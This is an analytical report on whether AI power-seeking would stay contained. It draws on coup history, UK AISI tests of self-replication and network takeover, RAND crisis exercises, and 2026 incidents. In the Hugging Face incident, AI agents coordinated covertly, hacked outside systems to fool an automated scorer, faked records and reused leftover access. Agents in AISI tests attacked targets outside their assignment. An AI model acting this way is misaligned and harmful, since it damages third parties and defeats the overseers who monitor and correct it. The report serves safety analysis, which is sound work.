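Even the winners had setbacks that they survived. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, but the Tlaxcalans sheltered the survivors. Afonso lost Goa within months of taking it and had to recapture it, and he failed to take Calicut and Aden. The Portuguese held ports and sea lanes but not the Indian interior. Spain did not conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. These conquests therefore support both sides, since a small force can grow alarmingly fast but its power may also stop at the coast for a long time.

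### From human plotters to AI systems

Human plotters need followers, and many governments have survived because plotters couldn't get enough of them. Railway workers stopped Kornilov's troop trains, and the Benin coup failed partly because other officers didn't join. An AI system that could run the trains and operate the weapons itself would not need to persuade anyone. Today's systems can't do this on a large scale, so an AI system attempting a coup in 2026 would need a lot of human help. It might get this help by "making a fact", or making the coup's success look certain, for example with convincing fake videos of generals declaring their support. Governments can prepare by giving commanders a reliable way to check orders and see who is still loyal.

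Copying makes it much harder to eliminate a defeated AI system. Moi could arrest the leaders of the 1982 coup, but shutting down an AI system in one place could leave identical copies running in another country. Hidden copies would be more like the remnants of a defeated insurgency. RAND found that rebels with a unified hierarchy do better than fragmented networks. Copies with the same goals might be as scattered as a network and as united as a hierarchy, though they could still disagree if they had different information or instructions.

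Speed could help either side. An AI system might seize a computer network before officials could respond, whereas Benin's government had time to ask its neighbours for help twice. In a longer conflict, RAND's finding that time slightly favours governments might not hold, because AI systems could become several times more capable each year, which human rebels don't usually do. People could also use AI systems to respond faster, if those systems were trustworthy.

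AI systems are physically more vulnerable than guerrillas in one important way. A small group of rebels can live in the mountains with little more than food and rifles, but running many copies of a frontier model requires data centres, electricity and cooling. Many of these data centres are in rich, urbanised countries, where insurgencies have rarely succeeded. A government or company that hosted the system would act as its sanctuary and sponsor. Getting every country to refuse to host it could therefore matter as much as finding the copies, and would also make Karnofsky's scenario of an AI headquarters on rented land less plausible.

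Successors are the hardest difference to judge. Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup in Ghana on 15 May 1979, and less than three weeks later other soldiers freed him and put him in power. An AI developer can prevent that sequence by shutting a model down. But the next model may come from much the same training process and have the same flaw, and its training data may include detailed accounts of how its predecessor was caught. Fear of punishment deters many human plotters, but it might do little to deter a model that was going to be replaced anyway. However, developers can study a failed model in far more detail than Moi could study his air force, and they can test the next one for the same flaw before giving it any power.

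### Which base rates survive

The 50% success rate for coups describes insiders, often with soldiers of their own, who chose when to act and had to hold one country for a week. That rate does not transfer to AI systems. Today's systems would probably do much worse at that task, though one that already ran a country's army might do much better. RAND's figures likewise do not give the odds of beating an AI system that had spread to several countries.

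The direction of RAND's findings about sponsors and sanctuaries probably applies to AI systems, because they need hardware that somebody has to house and power. The coup data's lesson about repetition probably applies too, since a group that survives one failure can try again and a failed attempt can encourage others. None of the successful coups gave the plotters control of the world, which is the strongest support for the view that power-seeking stays bounded. But people who seized one country needed other people to help them take the next, so this record will become less relevant to AI systems as they need less human help.

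## Controlled tests of AI systems and exercises with decision-makers

Coup plotters nearly always need help from other people. Controlled tests can show how far an AI system gets without human help, though most of these tests use simulated networks that nobody is defending. In exercises with officials, participants are given a fictional AI crisis and say what they would do.

### Could a model copy itself?

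The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves onto other computers. Its test set, RepliBench, covers four jobs: getting a model's weights, getting computing power, installing a copy, and keeping that copy running. In one task, a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud company.

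On 11 of the 20 self-replication evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, as AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

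RepliBench tests the steps separately, and AISI does not claim that a model passing every one could complete the whole process. If a model had a 60% chance at each of the four jobs, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). But with 20 unnoticed attempts, it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate therefore protects people mainly if somebody spots the failed attempts, and RepliBench doesn't measure how likely that is.

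These results bear on whether a seizure of power would stay local and whether people could remove every copy of the AI afterwards. Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that can't do the separate steps probably can't copy itself, unless it is hiding its abilities. AISI confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to, but had not caught one doing it unprompted during a test. The scores from early 2023 were therefore quite reassuring, but those from 2025 are much less so, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

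### Taking over a simulated network

AISI also builds simulated company networks and tells models to attack them. Attacking one of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to controlling the whole network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

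AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the increase could easily be luck. If both versions had a 45% success rate, a gap of at least three successes would appear about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, provided better evidence of progress. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version could not complete it.

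AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results in December:

| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
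| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for OpenAI's two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an unrelated technical fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

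These tests make spreading through a network look easier than it would usually be. The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI to respond to an intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, and a setup error let the models start further inside than AISI intended. The network was also small, had no real users, and was entirely on the fictional company's own premises, which is unusual today.

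How much the lack of defenders matters depends on how often they would catch the model. Suppose a model can complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones without a mistake, but each step gives a security team a 5% chance of catching it. It would finish unnoticed 19% of the time, or 72% if the chance per step were 1%. We can't tell from AISI's results which chance per step is closer to the truth. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

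Targets can also be harder than Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty class, "Elite", in tests on real, current software and hardware. Still, in about eight months, models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to beating a hardened one every time. Anyone who argues that security would keep a seizure of power local should therefore rely on people watching the network, because the models AISI tested have now beaten many of the other defences.

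Getting into a network is also different from keeping control of it. Nobody in these tests tried to remove the model, restore the computers from backups or cut the power, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether people could reverse such an intrusion.

### Would it stay within its limits?

AISI tested whether AI systems that can spread stay where their instructions tell them to, and published the results on 28 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, tested before its public release, completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's filters against such behaviour were off during the test.

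Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. Some of the 29.2% may therefore reflect confusion about permission. But Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets when AISI's stricter instructions limited the task to a list of local systems, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

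OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may respect limits in one kind of task and ignore them in another. Neither 29.2% nor 0% can therefore be taken as the rate at which Astra would exceed its instructions in ordinary use.

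According to AISI, the main weakness of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model might take more liberties when it thinks nothing is real, or fewer when it thinks someone is grading it. But simulation can't fully explain such behaviour, because AISI disclosed that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in July, in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge.

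The out-of-scope results weaken the case that AI systems will stay local because their tasks are local. They fit the earlier worry about a system whose goals concern only its port but which takes electricity from the city next door. They are much weaker evidence that a model seeks power for itself, because Astra was working on an assigned security task.

These tests also don't show whether a model would stop once it had enough, which is what the satisficing arguments are about. A direct test would give a model a limited target, such as keeping 100 spare parts in a warehouse, and leave it free to go on ordering. If the model kept the stock at 100 over thousands of orders, even when extra parts were free, that would be some evidence of self-limitation. If it ordered 5,000 parts within a week, an instruction to get "enough" would look like poor protection. Zero Energy doesn't test this, because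 it counted a run as a success as soon as the model gained control of the research network. Even a model that passed the warehouse test might behave differently with a goal it had picked up in training, or when there were signs that it might be shut down.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

The other kind of controlled evidence is about people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise that began in spring 2025. Participants played senior US officials advising the president, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had served at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, but only one of the 12 in the third did.

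In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
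|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as against Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI system | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread |

The players saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They found some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of essential services. But the disagreement suggests that an AI system could easily gain time by making its attack look Chinese.

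The second half was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. The week's delay could matter a great deal, because if the number of agents doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many by the time anyone knew that AI agents were responsible.

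All four groups wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, considered probably unworkable in his own study. The groups wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but they had no list of those machines and doubted that the government could do it. Many of the machines would belong to private companies, and some would come from abroad. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet connections that any joint response would need.

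Two groups also discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that people might smash equipment the country needed for its recovery.

This is discouraging evidence about reversal, because many of the players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. But the scenario assumed that the agents had spread, so the exercise can't show how likely that is or whether people would have stopped them earlier. Smith and colleagues designed it to find out what information, tools and plans officials would want, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs, so its four short discussions can't show how often a government would succeed.

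The players also had help that real officials would lack. They knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they had an obvious reason to suspect an AI system, and after a week the organisers confirmed their suspicion. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might still be debating whether China was responsible.

The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise *Responding to the Unknown* starts at an earlier stage. People from industry, universities and think tanks faced unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a single AI company. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure then complicated the situation. This scenario is closer to the conditions METR studied, in which a company could probably remove its own rogue agents if it made this a priority. It bears more directly on whether an episode would stay local, because the players must decide whether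 to treat the problem as serious while it may still be inside one company.

Neither exercise can measure resolve, because a player who recommends shutting down a city's water pumps doesn't have to live with the results. The RAND players did worry about the economic and social effects of emergency measures, and asked for better estimates of them. Real officials might hesitate for days before ordering a shutdown, or order it within the hour if people they knew were dying.

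## Incidents of 2026: how far AI agents got and how they were stopped

In 2026, companies and governments had to deal with real AI agents that, like the imagined ones in RAND's exercise, were out of control. These agents went beyond the limits of their tasks and got into other people's computers. None came close to disempowering humanity, so the incidents are examples of bounded outcomes.

| Incident | What the agents reached | How it came to light | Damage and repair |
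|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | Non-public files | The Australian government learned of it after 84 days | No sign of patient records among the files |
| OpenAI's research systems, 26 June to 20 July | Administrator control of a software server, then of a group of machines | OpenAI's own alerts, the first after one day; full public account after two months | One outage; OpenAI rebuilt the machines |
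| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Administrator control of parts of the company's systems | Hugging Face caught the intrusion within about two days and disclosed it after five | Agents copied private code and data; the company rebuilt machines and changed credentials |
| AISI's tests, 25 to 28 July | Real people and organisations on the internet | AISI's monitoring picked up odd traffic after about three days; public after ten | No harm found; AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left |
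| Anthropic's tests, from April | Three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed the breaches three to four months after the earliest test | Malicious software ran on 15 systems |

### From a test to Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other people upload, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

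The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can use a particular weakness to break into software. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Many of the tasks seem to have been unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI let outside researchers Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

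The agents had a limited aim, which was mostly to pass the test. Within hours they had found a way to work out the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They looked for ways to fool this scorer, and broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

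This resembles the earlier example of an AI system that has its nine paperclips but keeps adding cameras and guards to be surer that it has them. The agents' limited goal didn't restrict what they took, because they weren't confident that they had met it.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. But sharing a model wasn't enough to make them attack, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never found the messages. Of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Copies of a model may therefore behave quite differently at first but very similarly once they can communicate.

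The agents took less than 13 hours to go from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator control across several groups of machines. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of them stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process probably shut the agents down, since none had mentioned that their time was about to run out. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI, which was running the agents, didn't stop the tests until 20 July.

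One agent also showed a possible sign of self-limitation. It had organised much of the earlier cheating and was looking for a way to use Hugging Face's systems to swap its impossible task for an easier one. When its helpers found no way to do this, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But they had downloaded four private collections of code and some private data, and the repairs couldn't make that information private again.

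OpenAI also needed more than one attempt to remove the agents' model from its own computers, even during a major investigation. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they shut down one more version that they had missed. METR's earlier judgement that a company could remove its own rogue agents if it made this a priority still looks right, but people can easily miss a copy even on the company's own computers.

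### Agents inside OpenAI's own systems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that the agents also took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report largely confirms this. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of a server that supplied software to the company's research systems, and kept control until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of machines in the research environment, along with credentials for several connected services. They may also have exposed a small part of the system to the internet.

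OpenAI's staff did not lose control. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began to rebuild the affected machines. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover these events, so the details come only from OpenAI, though a company has little reason to exaggerate a story like this about itself.

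On 19 July, some of the agents, running on a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, found material that earlier agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access without repeating all the work. This may be the most worrying part of the incident, because lasting effects like these let later attempts build on failed ones.

### Breaches in other tests, and in ordinary use

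AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge. The agents had open internet access from the start, so they didn't have to escape from anything. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

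In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, much as the agents at OpenAI did. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it, and by a narrow margin.

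AISI is still unsure to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional. Some of AISI's instructions also misled agents into believing that they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But the misleading instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also entered four other services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026).

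The people affected by the Medicare breach waited longest to learn of it, except perhaps those affected by the earliest of Anthropic's incidents. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent bypassed the controls on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. There was no sign that these included patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). The Australian government learned of the breach on 10 September.

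Two reports from the autumn are harder to classify. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation into an AI agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness in it and reached personal data. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), from late October, describes agents that got into Anthropic's business systems through another firm's software. These count as episodes only if the agents went beyond what their operators wanted, so a break-in ordered by a criminal or a security tester would not count.

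### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had three good chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and found agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded and crashed the software server, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it.

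In response to that last discovery, OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI stopped the test 55 days after the first of them.

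The July repair fixed a server but didn't change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around the limits of their tasks, and that they did this more often as one training run went on. Carlsmith had worried that developers might correct a system's behaviour without changing its aims, and in this case they hadn't yet examined those aims.

Detection also relied heavily on the agents doing something conspicuous. The July discovery came after the agents had crashed a server. AISI's general security monitoring found its case because an agent was sending data out in an unusual way, and nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. Stopping the problem was much easier than noticing it, and AISI ended every run within an hour of finding out.

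Hugging Face found the agents without knowing that anyone was testing them, and cut them off within about two days of their entering its main systems. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff. A small charity might have taken months to notice the agents, or might never have noticed them.

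### Power-seeking or a failure of permissions?

Many people who dealt with these incidents don't describe them as attempts to gain power. OpenAI calls the behaviour "reward hacking", or getting a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

A more sceptical view is that these were ordinary failures of software and permissions. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that exposed company passwords in ten sessions over three weeks. Its instructions had sent it to a file where the company had unwisely stored one password it needed with several that it didn't. There is no reason to see a bid for power in this.

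AISI's case also partly fits this view. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products. If better instructions make that much difference, much of the problem may be fixable without changing the models' goals.

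The Hugging Face agents knew where the limits were, so weak permissions explain how they got in but not why they tried. Their instructions told them to use only one particular weakness, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart the company's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. Only a handful considered telling a human, and none did.

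In Carlsmith's example, an electricity system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better. By that standard, agents that broke into a company to pass a test were seeking power. The sceptics are right that the agents' purpose was modest, but this doesn't settle whether they were seeking power, because the argument for instrumental convergence does not depend on AI systems wanting power for its own sake.

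Wijk and colleagues have the best evidence about motives. They had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

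The 66 are the most interesting because they suggest that many agents sought access that might be useful later, as well as an answer to the immediate problem. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully. They couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

The agents put less weight on keeping themselves running than some accounts of instrumental convergence predict. Several ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. One still had a large budget but reasoned that its own chances were already poor and decided that the sacrifice was "rational". Such an agent is hard to deter, since the threat of shutdown means little to it.

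The attack is good evidence for what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, the claim that intelligent agents would go after generally useful things such as access, but almost none for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Nothing suggests that the agents would have wanted to disempower anyone to pass a test. Nobody has checked whether they would have stopped short of it, and that question was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

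It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face attack was a publicity stunt, because the victim went to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a stunt.

### What five contained cases are worth

People contained all five of the breaches in the table, and the agents didn't keep what they had seized. This supports the view that AI power-seeking would stop short of total human disempowerment, at least for systems like those of 2026. But even if each breach had an independent 45% chance of escaping containment, there would be about a 5% chance that all five were contained (0.55⁵). The record therefore rules out a very high escape rate, but five cases are too few to show that the rate is low.

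The sample also leaves out any episode that nobody noticed. A list drawn from public reports at the end of August would have missed the Medicare breach, which was by then more than two months old, so this list is probably incomplete too. The missing cases could include stolen credentials that an agent hasn't used yet, or a few copies of an agent running unnoticed on rented machines, but not a large, open seizure of power, which everybody would know about.

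Most of the known cases also happened in tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so agents in ordinary use should misbehave less often. But the tests took place at organisations unusually well equipped to spot trouble, and some of those organisations still took days or weeks to recognise it.

The known agents also did not try very hard to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their transcripts were interested in tampering with their own records, and about 7% managed to fake small parts of them. Nearly all of this was aimed at the automated scorer. The agents also often tried to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that any wanted to deceive humans. They warn that they could have missed cleverer attempts. The agents that Hugging Face and AISI caught were very conspicuous, so catching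 them is weak evidence of how long a stealthier agent would go undetected.

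## The record of human responses to warnings

Shutting down a rogue agent makes another episode less likely only if people also change whatever allowed the first one. Carlsmith thinks they might well do so. He imagines a serious failure leading to recalls, laws and treaties that would change the conditions in which people build later systems, and he calls this a corrective feedback loop.

He finds some support in the history of other technologies, including the American retreat from nuclear power. He also notes that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that armies seem to have used chemical weapons in combat less in the Second World War than in the First.

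Of these cases, the retreat from nuclear power most resembles a response to warning shots, and Carlsmith suspects that it did more harm than good. It shows that people can give up a valuable technology if it frightens them. But a country that stopped building reactors could burn coal or gas instead, and had little reason to fear that a neighbour with more reactors would dominate it. AI companies and governments do fear being dominated by rivals with better AI.

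Carlsmith also gives two reasons why warnings might not be enough. People may stop the AI behaviour they saw without changing the objective behind it. And some developers may continue even after everyone understands the problem, because they consider the risk lower than others do or want the profit enough to accept the risk. More careful developers would then feel pressure to keep up.

His example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He accepts that harm from AI may be more sudden and easier to trace. OpenAI admitted its models' role in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, while nobody can trace a flood to one company's emissions. But if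 AI capabilities grow quickly, people will have far less time to respond than they have had with climate change.

### "A collective shrug"

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Around 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would take notice if an AI system lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025, models had done both in tests, and the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It describes the response as "a collective shrug".

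*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly explains why people ignore warnings. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. *The Lemoine Effect* argues that the most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. When the technology improves and the alarm becomes reasonable, people have learned to ignore it.

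They also doubt that AI companies know enough to learn from a failure, arguing that developers mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, and six of the seven Apollo spacecraft later sent to land on the moon succeeded.

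Even a disaster may not lead to an obvious precaution. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and researchers still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory leak. Yet gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious, continued largely unrestricted around the world. The United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. If these cases are typical, the response to an AI disaster will depend heavily on what people in government have already prepared.

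MIRI researchers have also listed conditions that a warning must meet to be effective. They point out that a 2021 cyberattack on a US fuel pipeline, which caused queues at petrol stations, made a bigger impression than more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. Here is a rough assessment of the summer's breaches against their conditions:

| Condition | Breaches of summer 2026 |
|---|---|
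| Comes early enough to act on | Probably |
| Makes a strong impression | Partly: they made headlines, but nobody died and no essential service stopped |
| Happens suddenly | Yes |
| Surprises people | Partly: hacking is familiar, but 700 agents joining in is not |
| People blame AI | Yes |
| Turns people against further AI development | Partly: many want it to slow down, but the companies reject a halt |
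| A response is ready | Partly: there were proposals, but few had legal force |

On this assessment, we should expect a mixed response to warnings. In 2026, warnings drew a great deal of attention and led to some short, mostly voluntary restrictions, but there is little evidence that anyone has removed the causes of the failures.

Some of the attention came before the breaches became public. In early June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September, one of his two reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The breaches therefore only partly explain what followed.

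### What the companies paused

| Step | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models, August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments, summer | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December |
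| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | At least six weeks, until January |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on models it meant to deploy. The company also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic described its own pause in a post on 31 August.

About three weeks after OpenAI resumed its larger run, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set teams of agents to attack its defences, and the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training.

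The second pause suggests that OpenAI had learned to respond to warnings faster. In the spring and summer, it took 55 days to stop the test after the first warning sign. In September, it stopped training almost immediately. But the two pauses lasted only 25 days in total, and neither stopped it from developing more capable models.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the kind of corrective feedback Carlsmith hoped for.

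Anthropic's delay is the longest. It applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and the company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. However, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence that a company can restrain itself than that a failure will make it do so.

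A six-week delay could halve Anthropic's lead if it were three months ahead, and Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic would make a year's worth of progress at the old rate in six months, or seven and a half with the delay.

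Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

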